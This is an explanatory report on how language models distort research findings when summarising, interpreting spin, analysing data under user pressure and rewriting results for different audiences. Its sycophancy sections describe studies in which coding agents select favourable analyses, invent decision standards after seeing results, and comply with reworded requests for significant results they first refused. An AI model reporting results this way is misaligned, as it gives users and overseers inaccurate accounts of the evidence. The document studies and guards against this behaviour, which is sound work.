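The loss can build up when one model summarises another's summary, as may happen inside an agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain than the originals after one paraphrase, and 40% after five paraphrases in a row.

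Belem and colleagues got better results from specific instructions than the earlier study had from a general request for accuracy. They told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the level of certainty unchanged. Together these instructions cut the share of altered news sentences from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction about certainty removed the tilt towards overstatement, leaving increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. That reduces the average bias, but any one summary still has a high risk of distortion.

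Lowering the temperature does not reliably help either. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, but in Belem and colleagues' study, temperature 0 made distortion more common in all five models. The two studies measured different things in different models, so a team would have to test the setting on its own task.

### Which omissions change the conclusion

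Grawitch argues that readers want a summary to explain what a finding means, and that scientists also generalise when they discuss their results. On this view, Peters and Chin-Yee mostly measured how far summaries depart from the wording of unusually cautious texts, not whether they mislead readers.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how faithful the summaries were to their sources, not how many were false. They say that broad claims can be justified and that they didn't judge whether these ones were. In the multidisciplinary journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion. But someone who asks only for a summary hasn't asked the model to extend the findings, and can't see where it has done so.

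To judge whether a missing detail matters, a reviewer can ask whether restoring it would change what the reader concludes or does. Restoring "was associated" where a summary says "is associated" clearly wouldn't. In another summary, DeepSeek made a more serious change. The abstract concluded that a procedure for patients whose poor circulation threatened a limb "was safe and could be performed successfully", but DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". A surgeon can complete an operation successfully without the patient being better off than with another treatment, so the original wording could lead a reader to a different conclusion.

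LLaMA 3.3's summary of a diabetes trial left out several details. The paper concluded that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. The summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. General readers don't need the doses, but without the placebo and the 26 weeks, they might assume that dulaglutide beats existing drugs or works for years. The summary also added that the drug was safe, a claim the paper's conclusion did not make.

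An evaluation therefore has to check for missing facts as well as unsupported claims. Princeton CITP's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* describes a benchmark in which a system scores well only if it avoids wrong claims and covers the key facts.

Which facts are key depends on the reader. The tutoring study covered only one school district, which matters little to the official who runs that district but a great deal to officials in other districts. All of them need to know that the pupils chose whether to have tutoring.

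### When the source already oversells its results

A faithful summary of a misleading paper will also mislead. Spin is reporting that, intentionally or not, makes a study's results look more favourable than they are. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes three main forms: reporting results selectively, drawing conclusions that the results don't support, and extending the results to people the study didn't cover. The paper cites manual audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of clinical trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field.

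*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether spin sways models. It used 30 pairs of abstracts that Boutron and colleagues prepared in 2014 for an experiment on human experts. Each pair described one cancer trial that found no statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome, the result the trial mainly set out to measure. One abstract contained spin, and Boutron's team had edited the other to remove it. Both versions called the drugs "treatment A" and "comparator B" so that a drug's reputation could not influence how the abstract was interpreted.

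In one breast cancer trial, the 95% interval for the rate of disease progression with treatment A ran from 26% lower than with the comparator to 14% higher. The abstract with spin concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator, while the version edited to remove the spin concluded that it "was not more effective".

Twenty-two models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Boutron's team had asked cancer specialists the same question. When the abstract contained spin, the specialists' ratings were 0.71 points higher and the models' were 3.38 points higher on average. Every model's ratings rose more than the specialists' did.

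The edited breast cancer abstract changed more than the wording. It also added the death rates and another non-significant result, and left out a figure that slightly favoured treatment A. Some of the change in ratings could therefore be a sensible response to different information. But the specialists saw the same pairs of abstracts, so this doesn't explain why the models reacted so much more strongly.

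An inability to recognise spin doesn't fully explain this either. When Yun and colleagues asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Even the models that scored above 80% were swayed by spin more than the specialists were. As with the missing causal caveats in the previous section, the better models had the ability but used it only when asked.

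The researchers tried three ways of prompting them to use it.

| Prompt | Extra benefit seen in abstracts with spin |
|---|---|
| Rate the benefit (no help) | 3.38 points |
| Rate it, given the model's own earlier answer about spin | 2.59 points |
| Rate it, given the correct answer about spin | 1.94 points |
| First decide whether there is spin, then rate the benefit | 1.14 points |

The last prompt, which had models decide about spin before rating, nearly brought them down to the specialists' level, but it helped less in a larger repeat. The repeat used 150 abstracts with spin from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin. With none of the prompts, the gap was 1.99 points. Giving models the correct answer about spin reduced it to 1.05, while giving them their own answer didn't help. Nobody has the correct answers in practice, so having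 models decide first remains the most useful of the three prompts, though a team should expect only a partial improvement from it.

Yun and colleagues also had all 22 models rewrite the cancer abstracts in plain language for a ten-year-old. Three models then rated the treatments from these rewrites alone. Their ratings were still 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original contained spin, so simplifying the text hadn't removed the spin. The gap depended more on which model rated the treatments than on which model rewrote the abstracts. Since the raters were susceptible to spin and no people read the rewrites, the experiment can't show how strongly a patient would be misled.

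All 22 models are now out of date, and there is some evidence that newer ones judge research well when asked to. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the strength of evidence in papers on microbes and cancer much as experts did. But these models were asked directly about the evidence, so the result doesn't show whether spin would affect an ordinary summary.

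### Working from the abstract alone

Many papers are behind paywalls, so a model may have only the abstract. Having only part of a text can make a model less accurate. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o1 whether each of 250 cancer trials had achieved its primary outcome. The model was right 97% of the time with the title and full abstract, and 92% with only the abstract's conclusions.

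Ten failed trials looked successful from the conclusions but not from the full abstract. In six, the conclusions never mentioned the primary outcome, so better reasoning could not have recovered the result. A seventh reported an improvement in a subgroup, and an eighth mixed the primary outcome with secondary ones. The conclusions of the remaining two reported the result fairly, but the model apparently mistook the standard treatment for the new one.

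An abstract can also leave out doubts that appear in the full paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used an open OpenAI model to rate how strongly thousands of articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the journals, the discussion was the most cautious of the three. In the other two, the humanities and social science journals, the sections were about equally strong.

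This complicates Grawitch's description of abstracts as the cautious part of a paper. Both views can be right if authors speculate more widely in their discussions but state their main result more carefully there. Thelwall's evidence, which comes from one model and one publisher, shows that abstracts can sound more certain. Because the model always had the full article, the evidence doesn't show whether a model reading only abstracts would pass on the extra certainty.

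Language models may also be removing hedges from abstracts before anyone asks for a summary. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" held steady. This fits with authors using models to polish their writing, but it doesn't prove that models caused the change, and other fields may differ.

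The best remedy is to give the model the full paper. When only the abstract is available, the model can still check whether the abstract reports the result the study set out to measure. Suppose the district planned to compare overall pass rates, but the study's abstract mentioned only that tutored pupils did better in maths. An honest summary would say, "Tutored pupils in this district did better in maths. The abstract doesn't give the overall pass rate, the study's main outcome, so readers need the full report before drawing a conclusion about tutoring."

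## Stating a verdict when the user wants a particular result

People who ask a model about data often hope for a particular answer. The official who set up the tutoring programme might write "Show that tutoring works" instead of "Did tutored pupils do better?" Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. It can distort a takeaway's verdict, or overall conclusion, even when every number is correct.

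The risk is greatest with agents, because one request can start dozens of analyses that the user never sees. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March had adopted agents that write and run analysis code.

### Two places where pressure can act

A user's preference can influence which analysis the model reports. An agent pressed to find a benefit from tutoring could report the 8-point gap but omit the gap adjusted for earlier grades, which favours untutored pupils.

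The user's preference can also influence the verdict the agent draws from its estimates. Even if the agent reports both gaps and both confidence intervals, it still has to decide whether to conclude from them that "tutoring works", "tutoring doesn't work" or "the evidence is unclear". It could write "tutoring works" and mention the adjusted gap as a technical detail. A reviewer who reran the code would get the same figures and find nothing wrong.

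A team therefore needs to compare the reported analysis with other reasonable ones, which can show whether the model chose it selectively. The team also needs to compare the conclusion with the full set of estimates, because the first check can't detect a verdict that those estimates don't support.

### Similar estimates, opposite verdicts

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured the two effects separately. They asked Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits. In an earlier project, 73 human teams had tested the same hypothesis on the same survey data.

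Each agent did the task 20 times under each prompt, with no memory of earlier runs. In each run, it wrote a plan, ran the analysis and chose a verdict: support, lack of support or not testable. The default prompt was neutral. A confirmatory prompt told the agent to explore other defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

In the table, an estimate counts as supportive if it links more immigration to less support for social policy and its 95% interval excludes zero.

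| Agent | Supportive estimates, default → confirmatory | Supportive verdicts, default → confirmatory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 19% → 26% | 2 of 20 → 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 23% → 25% | 3 of 20 → 5 of 20 |

Of the 72 human teams, 8 supported the hypothesis, and with the default prompt both agents did so about as often. With the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code usually supported it, although its estimates changed only slightly, possibly by chance. Codex's verdicts hardly changed.

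Claude Code's verdict could change this much because each run contained results that pointed both ways. With the default prompt, it produced an average of 53 estimates per run, so a typical run had about ten that supported the hypothesis. In one run with the confirmatory prompt, it reported that the hypothesis was supported because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction, a standard it introduced after seeing the results. In another, it wrote that the conclusion depended on how it summarised the estimates, then chose a less strict summary than its own plan required.

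Claude Code had been told to select favourable results, but the final question was still whether the data supported the hypothesis. An agent could follow the instruction and still answer honestly: "These are the most favourable results out of about 50. Taken together, the analyses don't support the hypothesis." Someone who later reads only the word "support" can't tell that the prompt asked for favourable results.

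A milder prompt told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimates stayed almost the same. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. With only 20 runs per prompt, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and it covers only one research question.

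### Asking for harsh criticism or good news

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, took the choice of analysis away from the model. They gave it a finished summary of statistical results, so pressure could affect only the verdict and the wording. The summaries followed four patterns:

- **Clear effect.** A large difference that held up in every check.
- **Confounded result.** A difference that disappeared after adjustment for the length of the responses being compared.
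- **Well-powered null.** No difference, with enough data (120 observations) to make a sizeable one unlikely.
- **Underpowered null.** No significant difference, but only 24 observations, too few to rule one out.

Each summary came with one of four requests. The neutral request asked what the data showed, and the honest one asked for a plain assessment without exaggeration. The critical request told the model to look only for weaknesses. The supportive one asked for the strongest evidence-based case that the findings mattered.

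The model answered each combination 30 times, giving 480 responses. A model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output, compared each response with the correct interpretation. It looked for factual shifts, which change what the model says the data show, and tone shifts, which change the wording or emphasis but not the factual conclusion. Each cell below gives the percentage of responses with a factual shift, then the percentage with a tone shift.

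| Data pattern | Neutral | Honest | Critical | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 97 / 100 | 3 / 47 |
| Confounded result | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 13 |
| Well-powered null | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 7 / 100 | 0 / 90 |
| Underpowered null | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 70 / 100 | 100 / 97 |

Balani and Panda conclude that factual shifts are concentrated in two cells, where they occurred in 97% and 100% of responses. But the critical request also produced factual shifts in 70% of responses to the underpowered null. The abstract describes the confounded result as blocking both factual and tonal shifts almost entirely. This is true of factual shifts, but the critical request changed the tone of 83% of responses to that result.

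The tone figures are hard to interpret where factual shifts are common. A tone shift by definition leaves the conclusion intact, yet almost every response in the 97% cell was labeled as both a tone shift and a factual shift. The evidence is clearer for the well-powered null, where critical and supportive requests changed the tone of at least 90% of responses but the conclusion of no more than 7%.

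The model's criticism of the clear effect was not necessarily an error. It pointed to the sample size, the suspiciously similar results across tasks, and the study's use of the same model as a judge, all of which a reviewer could reasonably raise. The user had also asked for a one-sided answer by telling the model not to look for positive interpretations. A better test would follow the critique with a neutral question, such as "Taking everything into account, is there an effect?" If the model still doubted a well-supported effect, the request for criticism would have changed its verdict. Whatever the result, nobody should present a requested critique as a summary of the evidence.

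**Did the rubric decide the underpowered case?** Most responses to the supportive request correctly declined to claim an effect and mentioned the small sample. The judge marked them wrong because they went on to call the result a clean or credible null, which 24 observations can't establish. That is a real error, the same "no effect" mistake that a model could make with the tutoring table. But the user wanted good news, so it isn't sycophancy. The 100% figure also depends on how strictly the judge treated phrases like "credible null", and the paper describes no human check of its labels. (The section on scoring covers the reliability of model judges.)

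Supportive pressure almost never produced a false positive finding. In the other three data patterns, only 1 of 90 responses to the supportive request contained a factual shift. In a separate check, only 5 of 480 responses made a result sound better than the data justified.

The confounded result produced no factual shifts in 120 responses, which suggests that a model should see the results of robustness checks and not just the headline difference. But the summary marked this result as having failed its check, so the model didn't have to discover the confounder. The summary also marked the clear effect as having passed its check, and the model still overturned it when given the critical request. The experiment had no version that hid the check, so it can't show how much the marking helped.

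Balani and Panda show that requests can distort a verdict in this way. They don't name the model they tested, so readers can't tell from their results which products have the problem.

### Whether more accurate models are easier to sway

An agent that refuses an obviously improper request may still give in to subtler pressure. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) in which two coding agents reanalysed four published political science datasets with null or nearly null results. The agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, but they complied with some reworded requests and searched systematically for analyses that gave larger effects. The results were more inflated when the study's design left more analytical choices open.

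Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether more accurate models are also more susceptible. They generated price data for 50 hospitals, some of which merged, so they knew the mergers' true effect. The mergers gradually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others, an average increase of about 4.2% by the end of the period.

Fourteen models analysed the data using code. One prompt asked them to determine whether hospitals raised prices after merging. The other two began "I want to show that", and one continued with the claim that hospitals raised prices, the other with the claim that they did not. A second version of the dataset replaced hospitals with shops. The models gave 2,160 responses in total.

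Accuracy measured how close a model's estimates for each department came to the true effects under the neutral prompt. To measure stability, Allen and Peterson calculated how much of the neutral estimate disappeared when the user wanted to show no increase:

share lost = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate

An estimate that fell from 2% to 0.5% would have shrunk by 75%. The most accurate models' estimates tended to shrink the most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 reported much smaller effects under this pressure. The researchers suggest that a more capable model can find more ways to analyse the data and is better at working out what the user wants, so it has more ways to comply.

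The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than the paper's title implies. A model that always reported no effect would be perfectly stable but useless, so a high stability score doesn't necessarily show good judgement. The more accurate models were also generally newer, and 14 models are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of other changes in how companies train them.

The measure may also fail to separate the choice of analysis from the verdict. When Allen and Peterson averaged the estimates, they counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model calculated a 2% increase but concluded that it wasn't meaningful, its estimate would be counted as zero, so a change in verdict alone would look like a change in the estimate.

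The other experiments don't show a consistent trade-off either. Claude Code and Codex both ran leading models when Alizadeh and colleagues tested them, yet only Claude Code gave in to the confirmatory prompt. Its estimates also stayed almost the same, unlike those in the hospital study, possibly because Alizadeh and colleagues required a written plan before any analysis and a table of every estimate, whereas the models in the hospital study were simply asked for an effect. Nobody has tested this explanation, so a team can't yet assume that a more capable model will be either more or less susceptible to pressure.

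### Defensible analyses that disagree

Verdicts can differ even when nobody wants a particular result. Analysts of the tutoring data could reasonably disagree about which earlier grades to adjust for, or whether to count a pupil who attended one session as tutored. Researchers measure the effect of such choices with many-analyst studies, in which several people or teams independently answer the same question using the same data. In one of the best known, 29 teams tested whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant difference and nine did not.

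*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated this with four models, using the football data, a randomised trial of AI coding assistance and a US election survey. Every agent received the same hypothesis and the same definition of the quantity to estimate. A model auditor then read the complete record of each run, including the code and its output, and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results. Of 4,946 runs, 67% passed.

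The runs that passed still produced conflicting results. On the election question, which concerned television news and political views, some showed a positive relationship and others a negative one. The runs differed in how many control variables they included, which type of regression they used, how they calculated uncertainty and whether they combined survey years.

Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents different attitudes to the hypothesis. Agents told to search hard for favourable results supported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told that it was implausible. Simply telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of runs from the agents under the most pressure, compared with 23% under a neutral prompt, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

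*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that a stated belief had a larger effect. It used Alizadeh and colleagues' immigration question and three more, on coffee, social media and gut bacteria. Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a short paragraph describing its belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, seeing the results of each round before planning the next, and then chose one to report.

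On the immigration question, agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration increased support for welfare, and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report the opposite. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The agents' results were almost identical in the first round. They moved apart as the agents decided what to try next, and further apart when each agent chose its final result. The agents reached opposing conclusions even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

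Checking the final reports would not have exposed this selection. A model reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and most human reviewers approved 31 of the 40 they checked. They saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99. The human reviewers often disagreed, so their approval is weak evidence that the analyses were sound, but it is better evidence that ordinary peer review would miss this kind of selection.

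Alizadeh and colleagues found no clear effect of a stated belief on the same question, which may be because their agents worked differently. Their agents had to plan before analysing, and the researchers averaged all the estimates. The agents in Miao and colleagues' study could see results as they went and reported only one estimate. The studies also used different models, and Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt. Still, a user's opinion plausibly does the most harm when an agent can try many analyses and choose which one to report.

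### Fixing the decision rule in advance

A decision rule states which results would lead to which verdict. The district could write one before anyone analyses the tutoring data. Suppose it decides that tutoring is worth paying for only if it raises the pass rate by at least 3 points:

- If the whole 95% interval for the gap is above 3 points, report a worthwhile advantage for tutored pupils.
- If the whole interval is below 3 points, report that there is no worthwhile advantage.
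- Otherwise, report that the evidence is unclear.

The intervals for the plain gap (−2 to 18 points) and the adjusted gap (about −15 to 5) both include 3, so the verdict is "unclear" for both. An agent therefore could not get a better verdict by choosing the more flattering comparison.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts largely to plans that lacked an explicit rule. Under the default prompt, 11 of its 20 plans had one, compared with 8 of 20 under the confirmatory prompt. Among the runs without a rule, at least 10 of 12 supported the hypothesis under the confirmatory prompt, compared with 2 of 9 under the default prompt.

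But missing rules can't explain most of the change. Only 3 more plans lacked a rule, while 16 more runs reached a supportive verdict. The totals imply that at least 6 of the 8 confirmatory runs with a rule in their plan reached a supportive verdict, whereas none of the 11 default runs with a rule did. Some agents in the confirmatory runs may have written weaker rules or ignored the ones they wrote, since only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. None of Codex's default plans and only 3 of its confirmatory plans contained an explicit rule, yet its verdicts were much more stable.

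A rule is therefore more likely to work if the agent neither writes nor applies it. The district could set the threshold before the agent learns what result the official wants, and ordinary code could compare the interval with that threshold. None of these experiments tested this. The closest evidence is Liu's test on simulated investment returns. There, a rule imposed by the researcher sharply reduced false alarms but made agents miss more real signals.

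Specifying the analysis as well can reduce disagreement. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it for good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one method, and the models may have learned the football study's findings in training because the study is so well known.

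Any decision threshold can give different verdicts for nearly identical results, as happened with p-values of 0.049 and 0.051, so the takeaway should always include the estimate and interval as well as the verdict. A decision rule also cannot show that tutoring caused the gap.

The easiest precaution is to ask a question without revealing the hoped-for answer. In the Balani and Panda experiment, 1 of 120 responses to the neutral request contained a factual shift, compared with 4 of 120 when the user demanded honesty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three models for general sycophancy and found almost none when the input was a question instead of a statement. If a neutral question isn't possible, Allen and Peterson suggest running the same analysis with supportive, opposing and neutral wording; if the verdict changes with the wording, it isn't ready to report.

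### Reporting many runs as a distribution

When reasonable analyses disagree, a team can run many of them and report the whole range. Miao and colleagues call their version Agentic Bootstrap. Agents with supportive, opposing and neutral beliefs analyse the same data and record every statistical model they try. Another agent removes analyses with major errors. The remaining results form a distribution, and the researchers check where a reported result falls within it.

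They measure this with an "m-value", short for multiverse value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

Suppose 200 analyses of the tutoring data passed review, and only 4 found a gap of 8 points or more. The m-value of the 8-point gap would be 2 × 4/200 = 0.04, so a report of that gap would be unusually favourable to tutoring. An m-value measures how unusual a result is among different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value takes the analysis as given.

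In an exercise that cost about $100, the agents tried more than 6,000 statistical models for the immigration question, of which 4,392 passed review. The middle 95% of their estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. A reader who saw only one interval would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

Miao and colleagues then compared the human teams' results with this distribution. If the teams' results had followed it, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the humans' and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05. Selective reporting could explain the excess, but so could differences in approach, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried.

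More runs don't guarantee a wider range of approaches. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, had models repeat a study that 164 human teams had carried out, and found that the models made a narrower set of choices than the teams did. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code ran about three times as many analyses as the human teams but rarely included countries in Eastern Europe. The 4,392 immigration analyses also came from only about 60 agent runs. Analyses from the same run build on each other, so the distribution is less precise than it would be with 4,392 independent analyses.

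An unusual result can also be the best one. Suppose 190 of the 200 tutoring analyses ignored earlier grades. The 8-point advantage would then look typical, and a result that adjusted for earlier grades would look extreme, even if the adjusted comparison were fairer. The m-value measures how common a conclusion is, and many agents can make the same mistake.

Even a good distribution of results doesn't determine the verdict. The blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) raises the question of what exactly to conclude from such a "glorified robustness analysis" and warns that nuance could be lost. Averaging the results would hide the disagreement among them, and counting votes would favor whichever method the agents used most.

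Finding out which choices cause the disagreement is more useful. In the immigration data, Miao and colleagues found that analyses based on how many immigrants already lived in a country mostly suggested that immigration reduced support for welfare, while those based on new arrivals were more likely to suggest the opposite. This can be stated directly in a takeaway. For the tutoring data, the takeaway could be that the direction of the gap depends on whether the analyst adjusts for earlier grades.

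## Rewriting the same result for different audiences

Once the district has reached a conclusion about tutoring, it has to explain the result to people with different questions. Parents want to know whether to sign their child up, the school board wants to know whether to pay for more places, and a statistician wants to know how the district made the comparison. A model can write all three versions in seconds, and most readers will see only one.

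### What can change and what can't

Versions for different audiences can differ in vocabulary, length, order and the decision they are meant to help with. *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026) studied how people who work with data share their AI-assisted analyses. Its participants wanted summaries to explain why an analysis mattered and what to do with it. One participant rewrote an introduction around the questions stakeholders had asked, and doubted that this context would have come from the conversation with the AI.

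A rewrite for a different audience distorts the result if it changes the conclusion, the size of the difference, the degree of certainty or the scope. One way to check is to compare what readers of each version would take away on those four points. A statistician's answers will be more precise than a parent's, but the two shouldn't conflict.

The advice can differ even when those answers agree. Free tutoring takes a family a few afternoons, so a parent might reasonably accept a place on weak evidence. The board would be spending money it could use for something else, so it might reasonably wait. Recommending tutoring to parents and caution to the board is consistent as long as both groups learn that the evidence is unclear.

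Every version of the tutoring result needs four facts:

- **Absolute numbers.** Of the 200 tutored pupils, 124 passed, compared with 108 of the 200 untutored pupils.
- **Uncertainty.** Chance could explain the gap.
- **Self-selection.** Pupils chose whether to have tutoring.
- **Scope.** The results come from one district.

The versions below include all four.

| Reader | Takeaway |
|---|---|
| Parents | "In one exam in our district, 124 of the 200 pupils who chose tutoring passed, compared with 108 of the 200 who didn't. We can't yet tell whether tutoring helped. The pupils who signed up may have been different to begin with, and a gap this size could be due to chance." |
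| School board | "In our district, 62% of the 200 pupils who chose tutoring passed the exam, compared with 54% of the 200 who didn't. Among pupils in general, the gap could plausibly be anything from 2 points in favour of untutored pupils to 18 points in favour of tutored ones. Because pupils chose their own group, these results can't show what a bigger programme would achieve. Allocating next term's places by lottery would give a better answer." |
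| Statistician | "Observational comparison in one district, self-selected groups. Passes: 124/200 vs. 108/200. Unadjusted difference 8.0 points (95% CI −1.6 to 17.6, p ≈ 0.10). The interval treats pupils as independent, although some share a teacher." |

The parents' version has no interval or p-value, but a parent would still reach the same conclusion as the statistician. A parent who read only "Tutored pupils do better in exams" would not, because that sentence, though shorter and just as easy to read, leaves out the uncertainty and the district.

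If the district also has pupils' earlier grades, every version needs to include a fifth fact, that the gap reverses among pupils with similar earlier grades.

### Three true figures for the same 16 pupils

The 8-point gap and the two relative percentages from the first section, 15% and 17%, all describe the same difference of 16 passes. They differ only in whether the writer divides the 16 by the number of pupils in each group, the number of untutored pupils who passed, or the number who failed.

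| Wording | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "8 percentage points more" | 16 ÷ 200 | 2 points fewer to 18 points more |
| "15% more passes" | 16 ÷ 108 | 3% fewer to 36% more |
| "17% fewer failures" | 16 ÷ 92 | 35% fewer to 4% more |

Even so, "17% fewer failures" sounds about twice as impressive as "8 points more". The statistician might also report the odds of passing, which were 39% higher in the tutored group. A parent could easily misread that as "39% more likely to pass".

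The figures can differ much more when most pupils pass. If 98% of tutored pupils and 90% of untutored pupils passed, the gap would still be 8 points, but the tutored group would have 9% more passes and 80% fewer failures. A reader who saw only the 80% figure couldn't tell that nine out of ten untutored pupils had passed.

Even doctors can respond differently when the same result is worded differently. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* asked two groups of general practitioners to imagine being a 55-year-old woman deciding whether to take medication. In the first group, 68% said yes when told it would cut the ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. In the second, 18% said yes when told it would raise the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both questions describe a fall in risk from 2% to 1%. The second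 question also referred to staying alive instead of dying, so the change from a relative figure to absolute ones may not account for the whole difference.

Relative figures similarly make people think a treatment works better and make them more inclined to choose it, according to the systematic reviews cited in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, a trial about statins. People judged effects more accurately when they saw the percentages with and without treatment. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* includes giving relative figures in place of absolute ones. Its example is a claim that breast screening cuts breast cancer deaths by 25%, when the same data show one fewer death per 1,000 women.

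A relative figure is acceptable if both pass rates appear next to it. The problem is greatest when a model reports the same result as "17% fewer failures" to the board that funds the programme and as "8 points" to the statistician who reviews it.

Another version for parents, "one extra pass for every 12 or 13 pupils tutored" (100 ÷ 8 = 12.5), implies that tutoring caused the whole gap, even though it sounds concrete. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids, reports that patients also tend to misunderstand the medical equivalent, the number of people who need treatment for one to benefit.

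### When words replace the numbers

A model writing for the public may drop the figures and describe a chance as "likely" or "rare". *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials that compared words with numbers in written health information. Readers given the common verbal descriptions overestimated the risk of side effects.

Models also have trouble putting probabilities into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions, each a set of 100 probabilities. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. A model lost points if, for example, it called a less probable event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely".

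The nine models, mostly small open ones but also GPT-5.4, usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same input again, but their phrases often didn't follow the order of the numbers. They did much worse on certainty than on likelihood. Giving them the exact values, so that they had nothing to calculate, didn't solve the problem. The subject alone, such as cancer or restaurant recommendations, could also change the scores.

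These results are a reason to keep the counts in the parents' version. The uncertainty is harder to convey, because few parents would want a confidence interval and models word uncertainty less reliably than any other part. A person could write the sentence about uncertainty once and have the model reuse it.

### Statements without "some" or "most"

Linguists call an unquantified statement such as "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" a generic. *Generics in science communication* tested how broadly different readers interpret them, using 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each had a generic version, a past-tense version and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests".

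The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The participants and models rated each conclusion from 1 to 5 for how widely it applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people") and how credible it was. The table shows how far each group's ratings of the generic versions differed from laypeople's ratings.

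| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Compared with laypeople, the specialists interpreted generics more narrowly and both models interpreted them more broadly. A psychologist who writes "people benefit from this therapy" may mean a narrower group than the public will assume.

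Changing the tense isn't a reliable fix. Participants overall rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, and slightly higher for credibility. But the drop was much larger among psychologists and biomedical researchers than among laypeople, who still thought past-tense findings applied broadly.

The researchers also asked which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose one, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% preferred the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in 52% of its responses, sometimes on the grounds that it was the easiest wording for non-experts to understand. DeepSeek picked it in 4%. ChatGPT-5's preference is worrying because so many people use the model, and because non-experts are the readers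 most likely to apply a generic claim too broadly.

These results call for caution. Participants saw single sentences without context, and a high rating could mean the sentence sounded broad, not that the participant believed it. About 93% of the "laypeople" had a bachelor's degree, so the general public may respond differently. The models' higher ratings may sometimes have been justified, since DeepSeek often cited related research.

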